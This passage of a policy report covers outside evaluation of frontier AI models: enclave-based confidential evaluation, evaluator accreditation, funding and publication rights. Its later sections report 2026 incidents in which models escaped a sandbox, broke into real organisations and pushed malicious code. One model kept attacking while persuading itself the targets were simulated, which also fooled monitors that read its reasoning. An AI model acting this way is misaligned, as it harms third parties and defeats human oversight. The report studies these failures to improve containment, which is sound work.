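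The paper's list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, so a developer would get less help from it with a request to change the weights. The developer could give the evaluator a separate copy to alter, then delete it, so that no change could reach customers. That copy would need strong protection against theft, particularly once the evaluator had trained the safeguards out of it.

Some of these controls protect the developer but reduce the evaluator's privacy. A developer that reviews every session also sees the evaluator's test questions and could train its next model on them, even by accident. The matrix has no column for this risk, but *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation's independence and results are hard to trust when evaluators lack privacy.

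### Analysing a model without copying it

Confidential computing could protect both sides. It relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that encrypt whatever they hold in memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Irregular, which wrote a paper on the subject with Anthropic, calls running an AI model this way "confidential inference".

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, would let evaluators study a model's internal computations without seeing its parameters. It combines enclave hardware with an interface that gives the evaluator selected signals from inside the model, and a controlled exit for the results. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how the enclave itself works. Put together, an evaluation would go roughly like this:

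1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that the enclave will run and on what may leave it. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip creates a new key to encrypt its memory. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software.
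3. The enclave issues an attestation, a list of these hashes with a signature that only a genuine chip can produce. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer put into the chip.
4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also checks that the attestation is new and not a recording of an earlier one.
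5. If everything matches, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in its encrypted tests.
6. The evaluator's analysis runs through the interface, which can answer questions about the model's internals but will not release the weights.
7. The exit filter checks the results and lets the approved ones out. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a very similar design from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. The interface would let evaluators record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, and compute gradients. It would also show which specialised parts of the network handle a given input.

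The exit filter is necessary because activations and gradients carry information about the weights. If a model has 744 billion parameters stored at one byte each, and the filter lets out one gigabyte of results in total, the evaluator can leave with at most about 0.13% of the data in the weights. A limit on volume therefore protects well against theft of the full weights. It protects trade secrets much less, since a useful description of the architecture might fit on one page. To protect those, someone has to judge what the results reveal.

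Each side may also want to hide some of its own code. Trask and colleagues propose a list of basic functions that can do calculations but cannot send data anywhere. The system confirms that the hidden code uses only those functions, so the other side can approve it without reading all of it.

### Trials so far

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which AISI and Anthropic ran an evaluation in an enclave. The evaluation took less than two hours and showed that each side could approve or block the other's computations. The trial used GPT-2, an old, public model, and public biology questions, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

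In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real confidential material (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). Two outside organisations had tested a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

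Trask and colleagues, who include staff from the organisations involved, report a computing overhead of under 5%. They found legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle than the hardware. The evaluators judged only the model's answers, so this was black-box testing with better secrecy. The test ran on a single GPU, and the system does not yet support the clusters of machines that the largest models need.

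Pour Demain has come closer to an evaluation of internals. It used Tinfoil's enclaves to run GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, together with an AISI tool that copies out activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% in normal use. The tool makes the processor send the GPU one instruction at a time, and the enclave encrypts all that traffic. They expect a better-designed tool to avoid some of the delay. Even a slowdown of a third would be tolerable for a single evaluation. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the result, but anyone with the hardware can repeat the measurement because the model is public.

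According to the ICML proposal, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the proposal's interface for studying model internals still has to be built and tested. No published trial appears to have used an enclave to let outsiders study the internals of a closed frontier model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

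### What evaluators still have to trust

An evaluator using an enclave still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the signing keys and writes low-level software that outsiders cannot inspect. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the manufacturer and the cloud provider work together to defeat them. In the Gemini trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services signed and verified the attestations, and some of its code was too difficult to rewrite in a form that AVERI could check. AVERI knew this and accepted that it still had to trust Google to some extent, though the enclave gave it more assurance than a promise would have.

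Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the enclave. SecurityWeek describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech placed a device between a computer's processor and memory. They could extract the secret keys of Intel and AMD enclaves from the data passing through. With those keys, an attacker can run AI software outside any enclave and still produce an attestation that looks genuine, even for Nvidia's GPUs. The device uses cheap, ordinary electronics, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

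Because of the TEE.fail attack, it matters who hosts the machine. A dishonest developer could use the attack to read the evaluator's tests or fake the conditions of the evaluation, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to steal the weights. The ICML proposal describes three ways to deploy its system, each distributing trust differently. A guarded data centre run by someone both sides trust would be the safest option against this attack, though probably not the cheapest.

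Attestation alone also cannot show that the evaluator received the same model as the public. It proves that the enclave loaded a particular set of weights, but the developer could serve different weights to customers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) addresses this problem with a public registry of results, which users could check to confirm that they were using an audited model. Its prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves and cost 2.2 times as much as the same work on an ordinary processor.

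### Whether security justifies refusal

A developer can reasonably refuse to give an evaluator a copy of the weights to keep on its own computers. Nobody can recall a model once it has leaked, as Meta learned with LLaMA, and a small non-profit is unlikely to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

Security is a weak reason to refuse black-box access. Anyone with a subscription can try to jailbreak or distil a commercial model, and even restricted models can have many users. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to dozens of organisations to help them improve their defences. David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access to it. A few more evaluators would have added little risk if they protected their accounts equally well. Helpful-only versions need more care, because a stolen login would give the thief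 a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

Letting evaluators read a model's internals inside an enclave is a harder case. The enclave and the exit filter would remove most of the risk of theft and accidental release, because the evaluator never holds the weights. Automatic expiry closes forgotten accounts. Hardware keys stop most password thieves, but not an approved user who gives friends access. Monitoring might catch that later, though it apparently failed to with Mythos. Evaluators will also remember what they learn about a model's design or the gaps in its filters, and only screening, contracts and careful handling of their reports can limit what they do with it. Developers already take this risk with their own employees, and RUSI's example of capability reconstruction involved a Google employee.

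Refusing access also carries risks. Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will remain under human control, including when governments buy such models for high-stakes work.

Developers can fairly object that nobody has shown that the inspection interface or the exit filter works on models like theirs. Testing this requires a developer's cooperation, so developers who object should be willing to help. The ICML proposal suggests a limited pilot facility. The pilot could start with an older closed model, whose theft would do less damage, and pay a security team to try to extract the weights through the exit filter. The results would also provide some of the real-world evidence that Hurel and colleagues want for revising their ratings.

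## Who should qualify as an evaluator

Enclaves and contracts limit what an evaluator can leak, but someone still has to decide who gets access. A rule could test evaluators for competence, independence and trustworthiness with secrets. To produce reliable results, evaluators need skill in testing models and knowledge of the relevant field, such as virology or network intrusion. They are independent if nobody with a stake in the result can influence it through pay, shares, future access or political pressure. They are trustworthy with secrets if they can protect a dangerous model and the developer's confidential information, and will not misuse either.

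Many evaluators would pass one of these tests and fail another. A specialist contractor may be expert in network attacks but earn most of its income from the developer it is testing. A university researcher may be independent of the developer but have no secure place to handle model weights. A foign government's agency may have excellent testers and secure buildings, but the developer's government may not want the agency to learn what the model can do. Even AISI lost early access to American models for 17 days in 2026. A single label such as "qualified evaluator" would hide these differences, so the rules should require a separate result for each test.

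### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have written a standard of their own. In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum: METR, AVERI, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio, Meridian Labs, the Collective Intelligence Project and a Princeton University group that runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Their first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe several of them:

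- The evaluator's payment must not depend on the results.
- The evaluator must disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
- The evaluator must be free to choose its own methods, metrics and criteria for success, and need not simply run the developer's preferred tests.
- Readers must be able to learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication.

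These conditions apply to an evaluation more than to an evaluator. The same organisation could meet them when working with one developer and fail them with another that insisted on choosing the tests. They mainly protect independence, and an incompetent evaluator could satisfy all four, so they work better as a minimum than as a full qualification. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, which gives the standard some official weight but doesn't make it law.

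### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would ask more of an evaluator as the stakes rise. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about the developer. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. They would audit the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. For example, an auditor might approve a company's flagship product without knowing that its staff use a riskier version internally.

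| Level | Time and access | What an audit can detect | Who may audit | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, control over filters, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | One organisation or a small team, with standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000–600,000 |
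| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Accredited organisations with varied income and cooling-off periods for staff who change sides | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Several accredited auditors whose pay comes from someone other than the developer, under an oversight body | Several million dollars a year |
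| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Accredited auditors, probably with governments involved and perhaps from several countries | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and they check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Only AAL-4 is meant to convince someone who expects the company to cheat, so Brundage and colleagues think it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

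The costs are rough estimates, and the top two levels were not feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper treats AAL-1 as the minimum for any frontier developer and recommends that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. But AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, and the programme to accredit them is another of the paper's recommendations. METR's access to Anthropic's internal systems since October 2026 may be as deep as AAL-2 requires, but access alone would not make its reviews AAL-2 audits.

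### Accreditation and licences

Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that an evaluator meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity, cybersecurity and alignment. An organisation would qualify through its accredited staff and its quality controls. People without accreditation could still do technical work in limited roles, so academics could help while they trained.

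A separate body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would oversee the auditors. The US Congress created that board after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body could withdraw an auditor's credentials, or check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing the results. Repeating an audit is expensive, but it would reveal more about an auditor's competence than an exam or written procedures.

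For Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for evaluation firms and that the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) certify those that meet them. The government would get a list of suppliers for sensitive work, such as testing AI for critical national infrastructure, and the firms would get a mark of quality to show private clients. AISI would need a wider mandate for this. The proposal also wouldn't solve the problem of access, because UKAS certification would not require an American developer to give a certified firm access to its models.

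Under a California law passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate organisations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Developers don't have to use a designated organisation. Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state can choose up to five organisations, and Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers by qualified professionals from 2028. In Congress, one draft bill would have CAISI do most of the licensing, and another would give the job to the Commerce Department.

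California's three criteria cover competence and independence but not how an organisation handles secrets, so a developer could still refuse a designated organisation on security grounds. Many of the bills also acknowledge that no standards yet exist for assessing AI tools or the organisations that verify them. If a state issues licences before such standards exist, the licences may show little more than an applicant's ability to produce good paperwork.

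Evaluators' skills also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. An evaluator who was good at that may not know how to test a model that works for hours with software tools. Accreditation should therefore expire quickly, and renewal should depend on recent work.

### Vetted defenders

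Developers already vet outsiders for defensive work and decide for themselves who gets in. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber admits cybersecurity researchers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the programme behind the limited release of Mythos Preview, admits organisations that want to fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

A bank in such a programme looks for flaws in its own software, not in the model. An evaluator may need a helpful-only version of the model, control over the filters and the developer's own test results, but the bank needs none of these to repair its software. The bank reports a flaw to whoever maintains the software, while the evaluator reports on the model to the developer, a government or the public.

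Vetting for defensive work covers whether applicants are likely to misuse a model, and perhaps their security skills, but not their independence from the developer. A company that relies on a model for its defence has a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier. Admission as a defender is therefore not evidence of independence, and it doesn't include permission to evaluate the model. Public bodies such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, might seek access for defence or for evaluation.

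These programmes could still make evaluation easier. A researcher who has passed a developer's identity and security checks should not have to repeat them to become an evaluator, though the developer should require further checks before sharing a model's internals. Defenders also use the models heavily on real systems and may notice behaviour that a short evaluation would miss, so the developer should give them a way to report it.

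### Who should choose the evaluator

The Frontier Model Forum describes a system in which developers choose to bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. The Forum wants assessors to have independent judgement, rigorous methods and expertise in the relevant risk, and to show that they can handle sensitive access before receiving it. It also expects them to get only the minimum information necessary.

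There are good reasons to let developers choose their evaluators. A company knows what expertise it lacks, and few experts both know a field well and are skilled at drawing out a model's abilities. A poorly matched evaluator could waste most of a short testing period, and the company could expose secrets without learning anything useful. The argument is strongest when a developer is hiring help, such as a virologist to design a test that its own staff could not. It is weaker when the evaluator's job is to confirm the company's claims to others, because the company would be choosing who checks its own claims.

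Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. A developer can get a favourable report without demanding one, by picking an evaluator with gentle methods or not inviting a harsh one back, and other evaluators will notice.

A regulator could prevent this by appointing the evaluator. It could also bring in people with security clearances, whom a company might struggle to find. But a government can have its own reasons to prefer a particular result, and Kalkar and colleagues warn of ideological capture as well as capture by industry. If the developer's home government made every appointment, other countries would have to trust its choices. Having a regulator choose the evaluator may not help much if the developer still controls who sees the results. When the US institute made Scale AI its first independent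 model evaluator, developers who tested with the company could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

An accredited pool would separate the decision about who is eligible from the choice of evaluator for each evaluation. An accreditor could maintain a list for each specialty, and an independent office could assign evaluators from it by rotation or lottery. The developer could object to a conflict of interest or a specific security problem, but an arbitrator would decide whether the objection was sound. Developers would find it harder to shop for a friendly evaluator, and no single official would control every appointment.

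The pool of accredited evaluators would be small at first. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Whoever controlled accreditation could also keep critics out of the pool. The paper suggests having several governments appoint and remove members of the oversight board, and drawing many of those members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Even so, a pool is the best choice for evaluations that the public or other governments will rely on. Developers could still hire anyone they liked for additional testing.

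### Who pays

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in money or model credits, and never makes payment depend on the results, though some assessors decline payment. This policy satisfies the AEF-1 condition on payment, but an evaluator may still fear losing the next contract if its report is critical. Declining payment doesn't entirely remove that pressure, because an unpaid evaluator also needs the developer's permission to test the next model.

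Other professions limit how much an auditor can earn from one client, often to 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier developers and earned the same amount from each would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to pay for deep audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could also work for clients other than frontier developers.

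The alternative is for frontier companies to pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, as a proposal published by Tech Policy Press suggests. Evaluators would then not need a fee from the company they were testing. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first contributions. But the Forum's members are themselves developers, so people outside the industry should decide who receives the money. A compulsory levy would also prevent companies from withdrawing their contributions after a bad report.

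Insurers could also pay for audits. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit, but only of the risks it insures. A catastrophe that a policy excludes, or that would bankrupt the insurer many times over, adds little to what the insurer expects to pay. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they find little evidence about which payment model works and do not recommend one.

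Charitable money can also come from people with a stake in the results. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, runs AVERI, which had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards the $13 million it needed to support 14 staff for two years. Fortune (2026) reported that its donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives, and an insurance startup called the AI Underwriting Company. Two of that startup's staff co-wrote the paper. These are the kind of connections an evaluator would disclose under AEF-1, though they don't show that the paper's advice is wrong.

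Banning everyone with ties to the industry would exclude much of the available expertise, since many specialists hold shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit. They would let other team members hold such shares if disclosed, and would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors.

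### The right to publish

An evaluator that cannot publish unwelcome results is of little use to outsiders, even if it is independent in other ways. OpenAI requires assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have published reports after such a review.

OpenAI has also released excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one clause, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, as is any work an evaluator produces with them. Evaluators may publish research for non-commercial purposes, but only with OpenAI's written approval. If an evaluator found something so alarming that OpenAI never released the model, the finding would stay confidential under that clause. Most confidentiality ends after two years, but that is a long delay for a warning about AI. The terms of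 the agreement are also confidential, so readers may not know what an evaluator agreed to unless OpenAI discloses it.

Developers do need some control over what evaluators publish, because a report could reveal a trade secret or explain a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it. A fair contract would let developers correct factual errors and remove dangerous or confidential details by a deadline, but not change the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor confirm that it is fair, with arbitration if they disagree over redactions. Evaluators who work inside a company need these protections as much as other evaluators do. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and by November Kalkar and colleagues had already pointed to tensions over publishing those evaluators' findings.

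### Small and non-Western evaluators

Strict qualifications could leave the work to the few organisations that already do it. A small group may have good ideas for tests but no money for secure premises, accreditation fees or lawyers. All of the AI Evaluator Forum's founding members are in the United States or Britain, so a rule that copied their practices might not suit evaluators elsewhere. The British proposal would favour domestic firms, which makes sense for critical infrastructure but would do little to help an evaluator in Nairobi.

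Many countries create little work that would help their own evaluators develop. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 legal and policy provisions and found that 90 provided for self-assessment and only 30 allowed for an independent third party, with some offering both. Dubai's international financial centre is an exception. In 2026, it built the most explicit third-party certification scheme in the sample, using its data protection commissioner's existing power to accredit certification bodies. Other countries could also start with an existing regulator.

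In China, limited access is a bigger obstacle to outside evaluation than a lack of developers. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. Chinese law restricts the transfer of some data abroad, and American export controls and investment reviews can prevent people from rival countries from accessing American systems. An evaluator could therefore meet every professional requirement and still be unable to work on models from both countries.

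A rule could make it easier to qualify by matching the security requirements to the level of access. Someone testing a public chatbot does not need a secure building, and with an enclave, an evaluator can avoid having to guard the weights, as in Singapore's test of a Gemini model. Small groups could also work under an accredited lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole evaluation, though the lead should not be able to suppress their findings. Local evaluators may be the most competent at some tests, such as checking whether safeguards that work in English also work in Swahili or Bengali. They would benefit most if other countries recognised their accreditation, because a small organisation cannot afford to qualify separately in each one.

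## What cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers need from each other

Cybersecurity experts and alignment researchers have different assumptions about what can go wrong in a test, and they would have to work on the same tests even if an accreditation scheme certified them separately. In 2026, several cyber evaluations, in which a model tries to break into computers, affected real organisations. A security engineer would look first for some of the causes, and an alignment researcher would look first for others.

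### Similar concepts, different problems

Cybersecurity experts usually start from an adversary, such as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, that wants something and looks for the easiest way to get it. A misbehaving model may only be pursuing its assigned task, and it doesn't need to break in, because its operator has given it an account. The closest match in cybersecurity is the insider threat, an employee who abuses legitimate access. But fear of prison doesn't deter a model as it does most employees, and an operator can run a hundred copies of a model at once.

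A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that its maintainers can often patch. A dangerous capability is a skill that a model has because its training worked. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank fix them or a thief exploit them, and its developer can't remove one use and keep the other. The developer can only add safeguards, restrict access to the model, or withhold it. Jailbreaks exploit a weakness, as attacks on ordinary software do, but developers can rarely fix it by correcting a line of code, and a model trained to refuse one prompt may still answer a reworded version.

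Penetration testers attack a client's network to learn about the network, whereas evaluators have a model attack a test network to learn about the model. Both learn more when the attack succeeds. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that evaluators can use a model's score on a set of security problems to predict how it will do on others from the same set, but that it is much less clear how well it would do against a real company. When an attack fails, a penetration tester has mildly good news for the client, but a safety researcher has to ask whether the model performed as well as it could.

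Penetration testers work under written permission that lists the systems they may touch, and they risk prosecution if they go beyond it. Evaluators have not always given the AI models they test an equivalent list.

Some shared words hide these differences:

| Word | Usual meaning in cybersecurity | Usual meaning in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A simulated attack on an organisation, sometimes including its staff and buildings, to see whether it notices and responds | Attempts to make a model behave harmfully or to get round its safeguards |
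| Threat model | An account of who might attack a system, why and how | An account of how a model could cause severe harm, with or without an attacker |
| Control | Any measure that reduces a risk, such as a hardware key | Ways to stop a model doing harm even if it is trying to |

### One evaluation, two kinds of expertise

In a test of whether a new model can break into a medium-sized company, a security specialist would build the cyber range, a simulation of the company's network, and decide what defences it needs. If nobody monitors the range for intruders, the model may succeed with an attack so easy to detect that a real company would have stopped it in minutes. The specialist would also make sure that the fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one.

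A safety researcher would draw out the model's full abilities, then read the transcripts to see whether it had refused, suspected a test, or found an unintended shortcut.

Cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers need each other most when deciding how to contain a model. Cybersecurity experts know how networks leak, and safety researchers know what a model may do when its task seems impossible. The incidents of 2026 involved both kinds of problem.

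### Tests that reached real organisations

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched its own records in response and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's disclosure.

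In Anthropic's three cases, Claude was working in or through a test environment run by the evaluator Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the internet connection was open. In each case Claude broke into a real organisation:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
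- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it searched the internet for others and broke into one. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed any of them until Anthropic's review in July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed either. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, had identified all three cases by the next day, and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. It said that both companies could have checked the connection or watched the tests more closely, but that it would approach the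 fixes as if it alone were responsible. The fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September, dated from January.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in an exercise where seven models attempted a security challenge a total of 122 times. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters. Across 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

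In the most serious case, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but the maintainer rejected it. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases avoiding harm had depended on an alert human and that the margin was narrow.

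AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left, and a faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds.

The institute's security team detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team started reading the agent's records within minutes and could see what the agent was trying to do. Together, the two teams stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

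AISI stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. This was true by an administrator's standard, because the agents did not attack AISI's own systems. But the sandbox did not protect the software maintainer, whom the agents could reach through a connection AISI had deliberately left open.

### Containment or alignment

Security practitioners tended to see these as containment failures. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, argued that Anthropic's disclosure held the same lessons as OpenAI's, where long-established security fundamentals had decided the outcome. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Scientific American that people were lumping together different failures: OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's tests were connected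 by accident, and AISI's were connected on purpose. He said all three lacked monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but agreed that dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start.

At first Anthropic also thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after closer study, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack until the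 evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of cases across the replications. The difference suggests that behavior depends on the model as well as the environment. The comparison is limited because the newer models' output correctly described the exercise as a simulation before they did anything harmful.

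Anthropic believes better containment would have been enough to prevent its four incidents. But OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox that was supposed to be sealed, so an evaluator can't assume isolation will hold. Alignment affects how often a model tests the barriers around it and what it does if one fails.

Anthropic's work on monitors shows why the two fields should check each other's tools. Some of its new monitors look for sabotage or recklessness in the model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated, as the model had. The company's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A record of network connections would have been unaffected by the model's explanation, but it couldn't have revealed the biased reasoning.

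Safety researchers can also prevent a security fix from creating a new problem. Anthropic added a monitor to some of its training environments, but changed the design so that training would not reward the model for evading it. A security engineer used to blocking whatever triggers an alert might not expect that doing so during training can teach the model to avoid detection.

### AISI's pause and the October changes

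AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had resumed most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With support from the NCSC, the government's authority on cyber defence, several AISI teams had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reconsidered how they design tests and test environments. AISI had promised that evaluators would have to justify internet access in each case and check that the intended solution worked.

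Live monitoring is needed because relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Australia's government has since published its own guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

The AI Security Institute also turned the incident into a new test. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The improvement Anthropic saw in its newer models was therefore not universal. Simulation let the institute study the behaviour without exposing another maintainer to it.

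METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. AISI said it also intended to bring in METR, but the two had not yet settled the scope. An outside investigator is especially useful because the developer and the evaluator may each prefer to blame the other's part of the setup.

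### Containment duties in an access agreement

Most access agreements are designed to protect the developer's secrets. RUSI's matrix, for example, deals with people who might steal or misuse a model. The incidents of 2026 suggest that agreements should also protect outsiders from the model during a test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices that the company now asks of every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. The evaluator's duties below come mostly from that list and from what AISI did after its incident. The developer's duties are a possible counterpart.

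| Duty | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Use a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model, and keep access keys outside it | Warn the evaluator about known ways in which the model has defeated isolation |
| Checks before a run | Verify the connections; have the model try to escape under close supervision; confirm that the task has a solution | Confirm in writing that its own prompts and settings match the evaluator's environment |
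| Scope | List the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt | Provide the same limits in any test it designs |
| Monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic; stop the run if it goes out of scope | Supply suitable monitoring tools and be able to cut off the model at once |
| Response | Preserve the records and alert the developer and anyone affected | Keep a contact on call and warn other evaluators using the model |

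Under the practices, an evaluator should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, as it was in Anthropic's incidents, the model has a reason to doubt the evidence it sees. None of the four prompts in those incidents specified which systems were in scope.

Telling a model what to avoid could interfere with a test of its propensities, since a safety researcher may want to know how it behaves without those instructions. Evaluators can run propensity tests in a simulation with no outside connection, and give the model explicit limits in any capability test that needs real internet access.

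Isolation also makes tests less realistic. Human attackers download tools and look things up, and a model without internet access may seem weaker than it is. Local copies of the tools and websites a task needs would restore some realism. For tests that still need a live connection, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is a reasonable safety check, but it gives the developer a say in the design of tests of its own model. An agreement should let a third party settle disagreements, and the evaluator should run the monitoring so that the developer doesn't see the evaluator's unpublished questions.

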